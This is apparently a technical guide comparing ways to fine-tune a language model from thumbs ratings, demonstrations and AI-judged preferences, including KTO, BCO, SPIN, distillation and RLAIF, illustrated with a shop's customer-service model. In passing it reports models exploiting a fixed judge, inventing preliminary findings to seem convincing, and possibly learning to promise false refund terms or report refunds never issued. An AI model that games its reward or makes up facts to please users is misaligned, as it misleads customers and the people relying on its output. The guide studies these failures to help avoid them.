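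loss for a thumbs up = λ_D × [ 1 − σ( r̂ − z ) ]

loss for a thumbs down = λ_U × [ 1 − σ( z − r̂ ) ]

The λs are weights for desirable and undesirable answers. If z is 0.2 and a desirable answer has a reward of 0.5, its loss is 1 − σ(0.3), or about 0.43. An undesirable answer with the same reward has a loss of about 0.57, and training lowers its reward.

The reference point, z, discourages crude solutions. Suppose the policy makes friendly openings more likely after every prompt, whether or not they suit the question. The rewards of the approved replies rise, but so does z, and the loss hardly improves. To lower the loss further, the policy has to make the approved replies more likely in particular.

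Measuring z properly would require the policy to generate new answers constantly, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a training batch with another prompt's answer. They use the average reward of these mismatched answers as z, or zero if the average is negative, and hold z constant within each update. Removing z lowered one model's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, from 53.5% to 49.5%.

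The shape of the loss matters even more. In KTO, answers whose reward is close to z have the most effect on the update. When the reward is 4 above or below z, the effect is only about 7% of its maximum, so a thumbs down that a customer clicked by accident on a reply the policy strongly favours changes little. DPO instead puts the most weight on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. When Ethayarajh and colleagues changed KTO's loss to a logarithmic one like DPO's, the same GSM8K score fell to 42.5%. However, KTO may also ignore answers that are difficult but correctly labelled, in which case Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more epochs.

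**Unbalanced ratings.** With λ_D and λ_U both at 1, the shop's 1,400 thumbs down would outweigh its 600 thumbs up. The researchers recommend weights that satisfy

1 ≤ (λ_D × number of thumbs up) / (λ_U × number of thumbs down) ≤ 1.5

With λ_U at 1, the shop should set λ_D between about 2.3 and 3.5. This range gives good answers at least as much total weight as bad ones, which is surprising for a method named after the theory of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they penalize bad ones, and that the opposite weighting may suit tasks such as preventing toxic text.

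The main comparison of KTO with DPO used public preference data and seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. For KTO, the researchers split each pair, labelling the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable. After SFT, the two methods performed about equally well, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without SFT, KTO did better on the three Llama models, where DPO tended to make the model ramble and invent whole conversations, but there was no significant difference between the methods on the Pythia models.

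In these tests the unpaired labels still came from pairs, so the researchers also removed the pairing. They threw away 90% of the desirable answers, leaving one for every ten undesirable ones, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still beat one trained with DPO on the full data. The bar was low, since none of the methods they had compared improved much on SFT at that size. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. Mistral-7B trained on the remainder won 63.1% of its comparisons, against 60.0% for DPO on all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, so this is better evidence that KTO can manage without pairs than that it is superior. (How the two compare for the same labelling budget is a separate question.)

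KTO and DPO also handle disagreement differently. Suppose 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B. The ideal DPO policy raises A's odds against B by a fixed factor, so B can remain more common if it was far more likely before training. The ideal KTO policy, with equal weights, always gives A. This is useful if the minority was mistaken, but less so if its preference was legitimate.

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for ratings that are naturally thumbs up or thumbs down, especially when one kind is scarce. They expect DPO to work better if an organisation already has preference pairs with little noise or contradiction.

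### BCO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, take a more direct approach. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) treats the policy as a classifier that has to tell approved answers from disapproved ones, with the implicit reward as its score:

loss for a thumbs up = − log σ( r̂ − δ )

loss for a thumbs down = − log σ( δ − r̂ )

Here δ is the reference point, halfway between the average reward of the approved answers and that of the disapproved ones.

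For two answers to the same prompt, the sum of these losses is always greater than the DPO loss. To see why, write a for r̂(chosen) − δ and b for δ − r̂(rejected). The two BCO losses add up to log[(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^(−b))], and multiplying out the brackets gives

log[ 1 + e^(−(a + b)) + e^(−a) + e^(−b) ]

The DPO loss is log[1 + e^(−(a + b))], which lacks the last two terms of the BCO loss. Lowering the BCO loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss, even if the two answers never appear together during training.

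The choice of δ determines how far the BCO loss is above the DPO loss. If the chosen answer has a reward of 3 and the rejected one 2, the DPO loss is 0.31. With δ at zero, the BCO losses on the two answers total 2.18, mostly because the rejected answer's reward is positive. With δ at 2.5, they total 0.95. Jung and colleagues found that the classifier did about as well as DPO when it shifted rewards by δ, and worse when it did not.

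The argument assumes that approved and disapproved answers come from the same mix of prompts, which real feedback seldom does. If the shop's model handles refunds well and missing parcels badly, most thumbs up will concern refunds and most thumbs down parcels. BCO corrects for this with a small classifier that sees only the prompt and estimates the probability that it came from the approved group. Each disapproved answer then gets the weight

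P(thumbs up | prompt) / P(thumbs down | prompt)

In a file with equal numbers of each rating, a thumbs down on a refund question with an estimate of 80% would count four times, and one on a parcel question with an estimate of 20% would count a quarter. (An unequal file needs an extra constant, which for the shop is 1,400/600.)

Although this weighting makes complaints count least on the topic where the model is weakest, Jung and colleagues found that it prevented harm. They took most of the approved answers from one kind of task and most of the disapproved ones from another. When a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of answer, KTO and unweighted BCO made the model worse on the task with mostly disapproved answers than it had been after SFT, while weighted BCO made it better. Complaints alone can't show a model what a good reply about parcels looks like, so the shop would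 do better to write some good replies.

In another test with ratings of GPT-3.5's answers, the plain classifier won 12.2% of comparisons with those answers, and the full method won 16.2%. Jung and colleagues also report that KTO improved results only about half as much as DPO on one dataset, which is hard to reconcile with the results from KTO's developers. The training settings may explain part of the difference, because Jung and colleagues used the same learning rate for all three methods, one-fifth of the rate KTO's developers recommend starting with. Each team found its own method ahead, so the shop should try both on its own data.

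Unbalanced data can also distort BCO's reference point. Ma, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) that δ drifts towards the larger group if a program averages all the rewards in a batch. If the shop's approved replies had an average reward of 1 and its disapproved ones −1, the midpoint would be 0 but the overall average would be −0.4. Keeping a separate running average for each group solves this.

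Ma and colleagues use such a method without any thumbs-down ratings. To teach a model one person's writing style, they treat that person's texts as approved and other people's as disapproved. On its own, this would also train the model away from ordinary good writing, so they subtract an estimate of what everyone's texts have in common.

### Turning scores into labels and pairs

Ratings on a scale of one to five need a cut-off before KTO or BCO can use them. Jung and colleagues counted only a 5 as a thumbs up, which is as strict as FeedME's 7 out of 7. A strict cut-off suits SFT, because the model will imitate every answer that passes. With KTO, the same cut-off would label a decent answer rated 4 as undesirable and train the model away from it. The shop could leave out the middle scores, or give more weight to extreme ones, as Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest.

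Two scored answers to the same prompt make a preference pair if the scores differ. Ideally, both scores should come from the same person, since one customer's 3 may be another's 5. The difference between the scores can serve as a margin in the reward model's loss, as Meta used for Llama 2, so scores of 5 and 2 would give a margin of 3. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit had shrunk at larger scale.

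DPO needs both answers in a pair to respond to the same prompt, so a good reply about kettles can't be paired with a bad one about parcels, however far apart their scores are. To get more pairs, the shop could generate new replies to some of the 1,400 prompts whose replies got a thumbs down and ask staff whether each new reply is better than the old one.

A few pairs can also help to label a larger pool of unpaired answers. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) train on a small set of pairs and find the reward threshold that best separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. They then label each unpaired answer good if its reward is above the threshold and bad if it is below. Training relies mostly on the real pairs at first and gradually shifts towards the labelled pool. A Mistral model trained this way on 1% of UltraFeedback's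 pairs, plus unpaired answers, consistently beat models trained with other methods on 10% of the pairs.

The theory is less reassuring than the result. Lee and colleagues prove that a good threshold exists when the rewards of good and bad answers are already well separated, but separating them is the difficult part, and forty pairs may not be enough to do it. The shop also has real thumbs ratings for its 2,000 replies, so the method would be more useful for the thousands of replies that nobody rated.

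### Feedback in ordinary conversations

Users who never rate a response may still give feedback in what they write, such as "No, I meant the toaster". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. One of them read 300 conversations, of which 223 remained after filtering, and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only nine were positive. The most common kind, with 37 cases, was a user repeating or rephrasing a request. People have much more reason to correct a chatbot than to thank it, because a correction may improve the next answer.

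The researchers then used Mixtral, an open model, to find the feedback. On the conversations they had read, it marked 134 passages, of which only 58 were right, and it missed about four in ten real cases. However, it did not confuse praise with complaints. It extracted 173,859 examples from the full collection, with about 15 negative examples for every positive one.

SFT on about 8,400 of the positive examples produced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model whose answers a human judge preferred to the base model's 77% of the time. Almost any chat data would improve a base model, so the researchers also trained one on random conversations from the same collection. Most of the improvement turned out to come from training on chat data of any kind. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on positive examples beat the base model in 78% of comparisons, and the one trained on random conversations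 did so in 75%. With two reward models as judges, the gap was 4 and 6 points.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues then used KTO to add only the negative examples in which the user had told the chatbot it was wrong. This raised the win rate by another one to four points, depending on the judge. The gains are small, but the data cost almost nothing to label, and a better extractor than Mixtral would make fewer errors.

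If the customer rephrases a request more clearly, the two replies can also form a pair for the clearer request, with the first as the rejected answer and the second as the chosen one. Somebody still has to check that the second reply is better.

### Clicks from a phone assistant

KTO has also worked in a large commercial product. In *ToolRec*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model for Xiaobu, an assistant on OPPO phones with more than 150 million monthly users. After each exchange, the model suggests things the user might ask next. A set of suggestions counted as desirable if the user clicked any of them and undesirable otherwise. The team ruled out DPO because two users almost never reach the same point in a conversation.

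The researchers gave each version of the model 5% of the assistant's traffic for a week in April 2026. The table shows how often users clicked, overall and separately for frequent and infrequent clickers. Relevance is the share of suggestions that another AI model judged to fit the conversation.

| Model | All users | Frequent clickers | Rare clickers | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
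| Before training on clicks | 30.95% | 83.30% | 9.39% | 97.1% |
| SFT | 30.98% | 83.20% | 9.38% | 95.9% |
| KTO | 31.67% | 84.17% | 9.04% | 95.6% |
| ToolRec (weighted KTO) | 31.98% | 83.58% | 9.45% | 95.7% |

SFT had almost no effect, while KTO raised the overall click rate by about 2%. But plain KTO made the suggestions less attractive to people who rarely click. Frequent clickers supply most of the clicks, so a model trained on clicks mainly learns their tastes.

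Luo and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting each example according to the user's habits:

weight of a click = 1 − 0.25 × tanh( (u − 0.07) / s )

weight of no click = 1 + 0.25 × tanh( (u − 0.07) / s )

Here u is the user's usual click rate, 0.07 is the rate that a quarter of users exceed, and s sets how quickly the weights change. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the weights run from 0.75 to 1.25. A click from someone who rarely clicks counts for more, and the lack of a click from that person counts for less. In a separate week of testing, this correction alone raised the click rate from 30.51% to 30.90%.

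The full system also gives extra weight to clicks on suggestions that operate the phone, such as clearing its storage, and ignores cases where users passed over them, so the recovery among rare clickers can't be credited entirely to the correction for habits. Clicks reflect curiosity as well as usefulness, which may explain why all the trained models gave slightly less relevant suggestions than the original.

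### Who rates, and what they are rating

Weights like these can rebalance the ratings when some groups of customers respond more often than others. Suppose 10% of the shop's unhappy customers click a thumb and only 2% of its happy ones do. Then 14,000 unhappy customers and 30,000 happy ones would produce the shop's 1,400 thumbs down and 600 thumbs up. The ratings would put the share of good replies at 30% when the true figure is about 68%. KTO's λ weights can correct these totals, but they can't recover the opinions of a group that never votes, such as customers who got a useless answer and went to another shop, because the log contains no ratings from them.

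Customers may also be rating something other than the quality of the reply. A customer who learns that the 14-day limit has passed may give an accurate reply a thumbs down, while a customer wrongly promised 30 days will probably be delighted. If this happens often, SFT on the approved replies, KTO and BCO will all teach the model to promise 30 days. KTO's tolerance of mislabelled answers offers little protection, because these errors all favour the false promise. The shop's staff should check the facts in approved replies before training on them. They should also grade a few hundred randomly chosen conversations, including unrated ones, to see how often customers' ratings match their own.

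## Can AI systems supply the examples or preferences an organisation lacks?

AI systems can supply both examples and preferences. A strong model can write demonstrations and pick the better of two answers. For everyday writing tasks, its work is often as good as what an organisation could afford to buy from people. Some methods need only demonstrations and produce the rejected answers or the reward themselves. The simplest of these barely beats plain SFT in later tests, while more elaborate ones do much better on reasoning problems.

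### Demonstrations from a stronger model

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the output of a stronger one (the teacher). The shop could give a strong model its returns policy and 500 old customer messages, have it write the replies, and ask staff to correct or delete the bad ones. It would then train the student on the resulting file using ordinary SFT.

Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, says that models of the GPT-3.5 generation weren't reliable enough to write or check training data, and that this changed with GPT-4. Within a year or two, models were writing better answers than most people could provide at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems.

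The student model learns whatever the teacher model's answers contain, including tone, layout, methods of working and mistakes. Distillation suits mathematics and coding because a teacher can generate thousands of long solutions, which few experts have time to write. But when the teacher has learned more facts than the student, its answers will include some that are new to the student, and training on these can encourage the guessing that Gekhman and colleagues measured.

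A common worry is "model collapse", in which models trained repeatedly on their own output lose rare facts and styles and amplify small errors. Lambert associates this mostly with unfiltered, repetitive text from a single model. Using several teacher models, removing duplicates and mixing in human writing largely prevents it.

A teacher can provide more than text if the developer has access to its probabilities. Suppose that after "I'm", the teacher gives "sorry" a probability of 0.7 and "afraid" 0.2. A written demonstration contains only one of these words, but the student can learn from the whole distribution by minimising

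− sum over possible next tokens of q × log p

where q is the teacher's probability for a token and p is the student's.

On-policy distillation goes a step further. The student writes the answer, and the teacher grades every token of it with the score

log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student generated "30 days" and gave "30" a probability of 0.5, but the teacher gives it 0.01, that token scores −3.9. If the student generated "sorry" with a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.7, that token scores +0.3. Training then makes "30" much less likely and "sorry" slightly more likely. This addresses the drift that affects SFT, because the student is corrected on text it generated, including text that follows its own mistakes. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with recent forms of distillation.

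The teacher and student usually need to share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the teacher is often an open model from the same family. It can also be the same model as the student, with extra information in its prompt. The shop could put the returns policy in the teacher's prompt and leave it out of the student's. The company Cursor used a similar method for its coding model Composer 2.5, in which a judge model inserted hints where it found a bug.

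### Licence terms

The main commercial providers restrict distillation. In their 2025 terms, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services or output to develop competing models. A model that answers one shop's customers hardly competes with ChatGPT, but the wording differs between providers, and a company that plans to sell its fine-tuned model takes a greater risk than one that uses it internally.

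Open models tend to have looser terms. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to train other models on Llama's output, but the name of any such model they distribute must begin with "Llama". Providers revise their terms often, so the shop should read the current version before generating data and keep a copy with the data.

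Public datasets can carry the same restrictions. UltraChat, a popular source of demonstrations, consists of conversations generated through OpenAI's API. Downloading the dataset from a third party doesn't settle whether OpenAI's terms allow a particular use.

### Using the model's own answers as the rejected ones

Suppose the shop has 1,000 good replies and no comparisons. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, creates pairs without a reviewer:

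1. Fine-tune the model on the demonstrations.
2. Have it write its own answer to each prompt in the file.
3. Pair each demonstration, marked chosen, with the model's answer, marked rejected.
4. Train on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the model that wrote the answers as the reference model.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

Chen and colleagues give an example about how commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration answer is that current data isn't available and that buses have historically been the most popular choice. The fine-tuned model instead produced an apparently invented figure, that 55% of commuters drive. After a round of SPIN, its answer described the options without percentages.

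The SPIN experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained with SFT on 200,000 UltraChat conversations, and used 50,000 of those conversations for SPIN. The model's average on six standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, with smaller gains each time. Further SFT on the full 200,000 instead added less than one point. After one round of SPIN, the model roughly matched one trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs that GPT-4 had judged, and after two rounds it scored higher.

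Later experiments are less favourable. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, started from the same model and used ten tests:

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Starting model | 38.56 |
| SPIN, 50,000 demonstrations, best of five rounds | 41.14 |
| SPIN, 50,000 demonstrations, last round | 40.62 |
| More SFT on 50,000 demonstrations | 40.65 |
| More SFT on 200,000 demonstrations | 42.01 |

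SPIN's best round beat SFT on the same demonstrations by half a point, and its last round didn't beat SFT. The main difference from the original result is that further SFT helped a great deal, mostly on school mathematics and on following exact instructions. The original paper's six tests didn't include one for following exact instructions.

In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared SPIN with SFT on three models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. After three rounds, SPIN's average score over four tests was within 0.2 points of SFT's on every model, sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

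### What the linear-SPIN theorem leaves

The proof by Swamy and colleagues that a linear version of SPIN makes the same average update as SFT is short. With a linear loss, each pair moves the weights in the direction

∇ log π(demonstration) − ∇ log π(own answer)

The first term is the SFT update. The second, averaged over the answers that the model itself produces, is

sum over y of π(y) × ∇ log π(y) = sum over y of ∇π(y) = ∇(1) = 0

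because the probabilities always add up to one. In any finite sample, though, the model's own answers add noise.

In practice, SPIN uses the logistic loss, as DPO does. Chen and colleagues had already rejected a linear loss because training can lower it forever by making the rejected answers less and less likely. The logistic loss's scaling factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start of a round, so the first update is still an SFT update on average. After that, the factor differs between pairs, and the model's answers become slightly out of date because SPIN generates them only once per round. The theorem then no longer applies, and SPIN's updates can differ from SFT's.

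But SPIN still learns what a good answer is only from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, training converges only when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations, which is the same result SFT would reach. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 overview, likewise describes SPIN as a way to recover "a demonstration-level policy". Any advantage over SFT must come from matching the demonstrations more reliably with limited data and training. The experiments suggest this advantage is small for the original method.

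SPIN also marks every answer by the model as worse. If the shop's model already writes some replies as good as the staff's, those pairs teach it to avoid good replies. Li and colleagues identify this as a source of instability. Their version gives the demonstrations a fixed positive target reward and the model's own answers a fixed negative one, so that training doesn't keep pushing them apart. It beat SFT by 0.7 to 1.8 points on average. Wang and colleagues add a third answer, written by the original model before any self-play, so that training still has something to compare when the newer answers become as good as the demonstrations. Their method reached 43.47 after five rounds, higher than SFT reached with four times as many demonstrations.

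### Learning a reward from demonstrations

An organisation can also train a judge to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers, then use the judge's output as the reward for reinforcement learning. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it works back from an expert's behaviour to a reward that would explain it. It also avoids the privacy risk of showing data to annotators, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2025 survey, identifies as a difficulty with collecting comparisons. This risk matters to the shop because its customers write about their addresses and orders.

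*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version called Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL). The judge reads a prompt and one answer, and estimates the probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. That probability is the policy's reward. The judge and policy train together, so if the policy learns to copy the staff's usual greeting, the greeting no longer helps the judge identify demonstrations and it has to find another difference. Ideally, the remaining differences will increasingly concern quality.

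The judge has to keep learning for this to work. Bou and colleagues asked a model for research abstracts without naming a subject, though all the demonstrations were biomedical. With a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was given a real abstract beside each generated one and told that the real ones were biomedical, the reward rose steadily, but 125 of the last 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. When the judge trained alongside the model, nearly all the abstracts were biomedical and their subjects remained varied.

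*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a judge that compares an expert's demonstration with the policy's answer and tries to pick the expert's. A judge given only one answer at a time has to guess once the policy is as good as the expert, which makes the rewards random. The paper's judge can return a tie instead. Removing that option lowered a small model's accuracy on mathematics from 41.3% to 38.6%.

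The table shows the percentage of test problems that models solved after each kind of training. The learned reward used only correct answers, while the training in the last column used a verifier. The RAL results are for the largest judge reported for each task.

| Task | Source | SFT | Learned reward | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combining four numbers to make 24 | Cai and colleagues | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
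| General mathematics, 7-billion-parameter model | Cai and colleagues | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | Bou and colleagues | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Writing code to reach a target number | Bou and colleagues | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Working out a molecule's formula | Bou and colleagues | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

These gains over SFT are much larger than SPIN's. Cai and colleagues also tested a method close to SPIN, three rounds of DPO with the expert's answer as the chosen response and the model's as the rejected one. It scored 40.4% on the number puzzle, no better than SFT, and 36.9% on general mathematics, which was worse than SFT.

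However, the comparison makes the learned reward look better than it is. Most of these demonstrations give only a final answer, so SFT trains the model to state, for example, the product of two large numbers without working it out, while reinforcement learning lets the model reason first. Demonstrations with full working might have closed much of the gap, and SFT did much better than the learned reward where reasoning seems to matter less, as with molecular formulas. Bou and colleagues also trained RAL for longer than the verifier-based models, and some tasks needed a judge many times larger than the policy. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method, but it needs the expert's reasoning as well as the answers.

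On tasks without a right answer, training rewards the model for resembling the demonstrations, which isn't always what an organisation wants. Bou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. Biomedical researchers shown a real and a generated abstract mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time, compared with 44% before training and 21% to 37% for three leading commercial models. The margin of error was about nine points, so the evidence that training improved the model is weak. The abstracts also became more convincing partly by citing preliminary findings, which the model must have made up because it had only the title. A shop that used the same method without putting order details in the prompt could get a model that reports refunds nobody has issued.

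If the shop has a few comparisons as well as its demonstrations, it can fit one reward to both. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback*, choose the reward that maximises

α × (fit to demonstrations) + (fit to comparisons)

where the first term measures how probable the demonstrations are under the best policy for that reward. With α at zero, this is ordinary RLHF, whose reward model ignores the demonstrations. They report that the joint method beats RLHF and DPO by the widest margins when good preference data is scarce.

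### Preferences from an AI judge

Having a strong model compare the answers is usually simpler. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the first well-documented use of this method at scale, and its paper introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF). People write a list of principles, the constitution, and a model applies them in two ways.

For demonstrations, the model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a principle drawn from the list, and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, the final answer goes into the SFT dataset. For preferences, a model reads two answers and one or more principles and chooses between the answers. Early versions of this method compared the probabilities the model gave to "A" and "B" as its next token, while current judges usually write out their reasoning first. The rest of the pipeline is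 the same as in RLHF.

The shop's constitution might include the rule "Prefer the reply that gives only time limits found in the returns policy." People still decide what counts as better, but they write it down once instead of judging thousands of pairs.

UltraFeedback uses scores instead of direct comparisons. A pool of models supplied four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated the answers for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. The version that many DPO projects use pairs the highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with one of the other three, as the rejected one.

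A newer approach gives the judge a separate checklist, or rubric, for each prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. It has hard rules, such as including exactly five artefacts from different cultures, and looser principles, such as avoiding irrelevant detail. A model can write the rubric as well as apply it, and the score can be used directly as a reward. For a kettle complaint, the shop's rubric might give five points for the correct deadline and two for an apology, and deduct two for asking for an order number the customer has already supplied.

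An organisation can also download a reward model that someone else trained, as Amazon's researchers did for Rufus-Air. This takes the least effort, but the model's scoring criteria are already fixed. It wasn't trained on the shop's returns policy, so it may score a polite answer with the wrong deadline above a curt answer with the right one. With a general-purpose judge, the shop can at least include the policy in the prompt. Lambert thinks most organisations don't need to train their own judge unless the task depends on a lot of private information.

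### Do AI labels work as well as human ones?

On everyday chat, AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported in 2023 that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons between chatbots, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

The quality of the trained model matters more than agreement on labels, and Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI feedback on that measure. They trained one summarisation model on human preferences and another on preferences from a language model, whose choices matched the human ones about 78% of the time. People preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to the SFT model's 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback model's summaries to the SFT model's 71% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

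Summaries and chat are favourable cases for AI feedback. Lambert cites work in which the best results on broader tests, including reasoning, came from sending the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. The major laboratories also still buy human preference data and treat it as a competitive advantage, although they publish little about how much it helps. Lambert recommends that an organisation just starting out try AI feedback first, and estimates that it costs less than a hundredth as much per label as human feedback.

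AI feedback may be unnecessary if the model judging the answers could have written them instead. Sharma, Keh and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many RLAIF projects used demonstrations from a weaker model, such as GPT-3.5, and preferences from a stronger one, such as GPT-4. When they used GPT-4 to write the demonstrations too, plain SFT did as well as or better than the RLAIF pipelines. Much of the apparent benefit of reinforcement learning had come from using a stronger model for the preferences than for the demonstrations. The size of the benefit also varied with the base model and the judge, so this doesn't show that preferences are useless after good SFT. But an organisation with access to a strong model should use it to write replies before using it to compare a weaker model's replies.

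### What recent open pipelines use

Open pipelines now use synthetic data on a scale that few organisations could match with human writers. Lambert gives approximate sizes for three influential sets of demonstrations, from which the average length follows:

| Dataset | Examples | Total training tokens | Tokens per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca (2023) | 52,000 | 10 million | 200 |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | about 1 million | 500 million | 500 |
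| OpenThoughts 3 (2025) | about 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 |

Between Alpaca and OpenThoughts 3, the number of examples grew about twentyfold and their average length about fiftyfold. Most of the later growth comes from long written-out reasoning. These datasets are meant for training general-purpose assistants or reasoning models, so their sizes aren't targets for an organisation that wants a consistent tone.

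The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) also used AI systems to supply preference data for Tülu 3. It used about 270,000 preference pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. Various models, including Tülu 3's own SFT model, answered each prompt, and GPT-4o scored the answers following the UltraFeedback method. Including the SFT model's own answers kept part of the data on-policy.

For Olmo 3 in 2025, Ai2 made many of its preference pairs without having a judge compare the answers. It took the chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one, assuming the larger model would nearly always do better. The preference sets for the Olmo 3 models contained a couple of hundred thousand pairs each. The shop could do the same with any two models of clearly different ability, as long as both answer the same message and staff check a sample of the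 pairs.

NVIDIA still uses some human judgements, combining its HelpSteer data with feedback from language models to train its recent Nemotron models.

### Inherited bias and dependence

Lambert describes human preferences as noisy but with little bias, and AI preferences as having little noise but more bias. The difference affects what more data can fix. If reviewers sometimes click the wrong reply at random, extra labels average out the errors. If an AI judge consistently prefers replies with bullet points, 100,000 labels will teach that preference more firmly than 1,000. (Human labellers have shared biases too, such as a liking for length, so the contrast is only a rule of thumb.)

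AI judges also tend to rate their own answers above those of other models. If an organisation uses one model to write the demonstrations, compare the answers and test the result, its scores could rise simply because the model being trained is becoming more like the judge. Using a different model for the final test helps, but models trained on one another's output may favour the same kinds of answers.

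The shop can check a judge with about 200 pairs that its own staff have compared. If two employees agree on 75% of them and the judge agrees with each employee about as often, it is probably good enough for routine labelling. With 200 pairs the margin of error is about six percentage points, so 72% agreement isn't clearly worse. The staff should also read the disagreements, because a judge that usually errs towards longer replies will cause more trouble than one whose errors have no pattern. Showing each pair in both orders reveals whether the judge favours the first reply.

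Preferences keep the shop dependent on the model's supplier for longer than demonstrations do. Once the shop has a checked file of replies, it can keep using it even if the teacher is withdrawn or becomes more expensive, as long as the licence allows. Preference pairs become less useful as the shop's model improves, so the shop will need the judge again to label new ones. If the provider has replaced the judge by then, the new one may rank replies differently, and the shop will have to repeat its check against the staff's choices before mixing the new labels with the old.

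## For the same annotation budget, which data gives the better model?

An organisation that starts from a base model and can afford fewer than about 1,000 labels usually gets the best results by collecting only demonstrations. With several thousand labels, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons tends to work better, and most of the mixture can be comparisons. Collecting only comparisons often works badly, because the model first needs examples of the kind of answer it should write. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the number of labels at which a mixture becomes better probably depends on how good the demonstrations are.

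### InstructGPT's extra labels

InstructGPT is the best-known evidence that RLHF beats SFT. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. Against the SFT model of the same size, InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time. (It's odd that the SFT model lost slightly more often than the prompted one, which it outranked overall, but the margins of error overlap.)

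These win rates compare models trained on unequal annotation budgets. Counting each ranking as one label, the RLHF model learned from about 46,000 human labels, 3.6 times as many as the SFT model. The researchers had no SFT model trained on 46,000 demonstrations for comparison. They also used the reward model to choose which version of the SFT model to keep, so the SFT model benefited a little from the rankings too.

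More demonstrations of the wrong kind might not have closed the gap. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. These models won only 29.8% and 26.8% of their comparisons with the SFT model, respectively. The collections were weighted towards tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two kinds of task made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted.

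### Five ways to split a budget

Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, compared the two kinds of data with the total held fixed. (Raghavendra also led the 2024 tests of the superficial alignment hypothesis.) They set budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples and gave demonstrations all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none of each. Preference pairs made up the rest. With a budget of 10,000 and a quarter for demonstrations, for instance, a model went through SFT on 2,500 examples and then DPO on 7,500 pairs. The researchers did more than 1,000 training runs on Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, covering four tasks:

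| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Summaries from Reddit | Human comparisons of summaries | GPT-4o chooses between the model's summary and a reference |
| Helpfulness | The best-rated answers in HelpSteer | The best- and worst-rated answers in HelpSteer | GPT-4o chooses between the model's answer and a reference |
| Following exact instructions | Tülu 3's public data | Tülu 3's public data | IFEval, which a program can score |
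| School mathematics | GPT-4o's correct solutions | A small Llama model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K |

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. The best share of preference pairs grew with the budget, and the researchers suggest about three pairs for every demonstration. KTO, which learns from unpaired ratings, showed a similar pattern to DPO.

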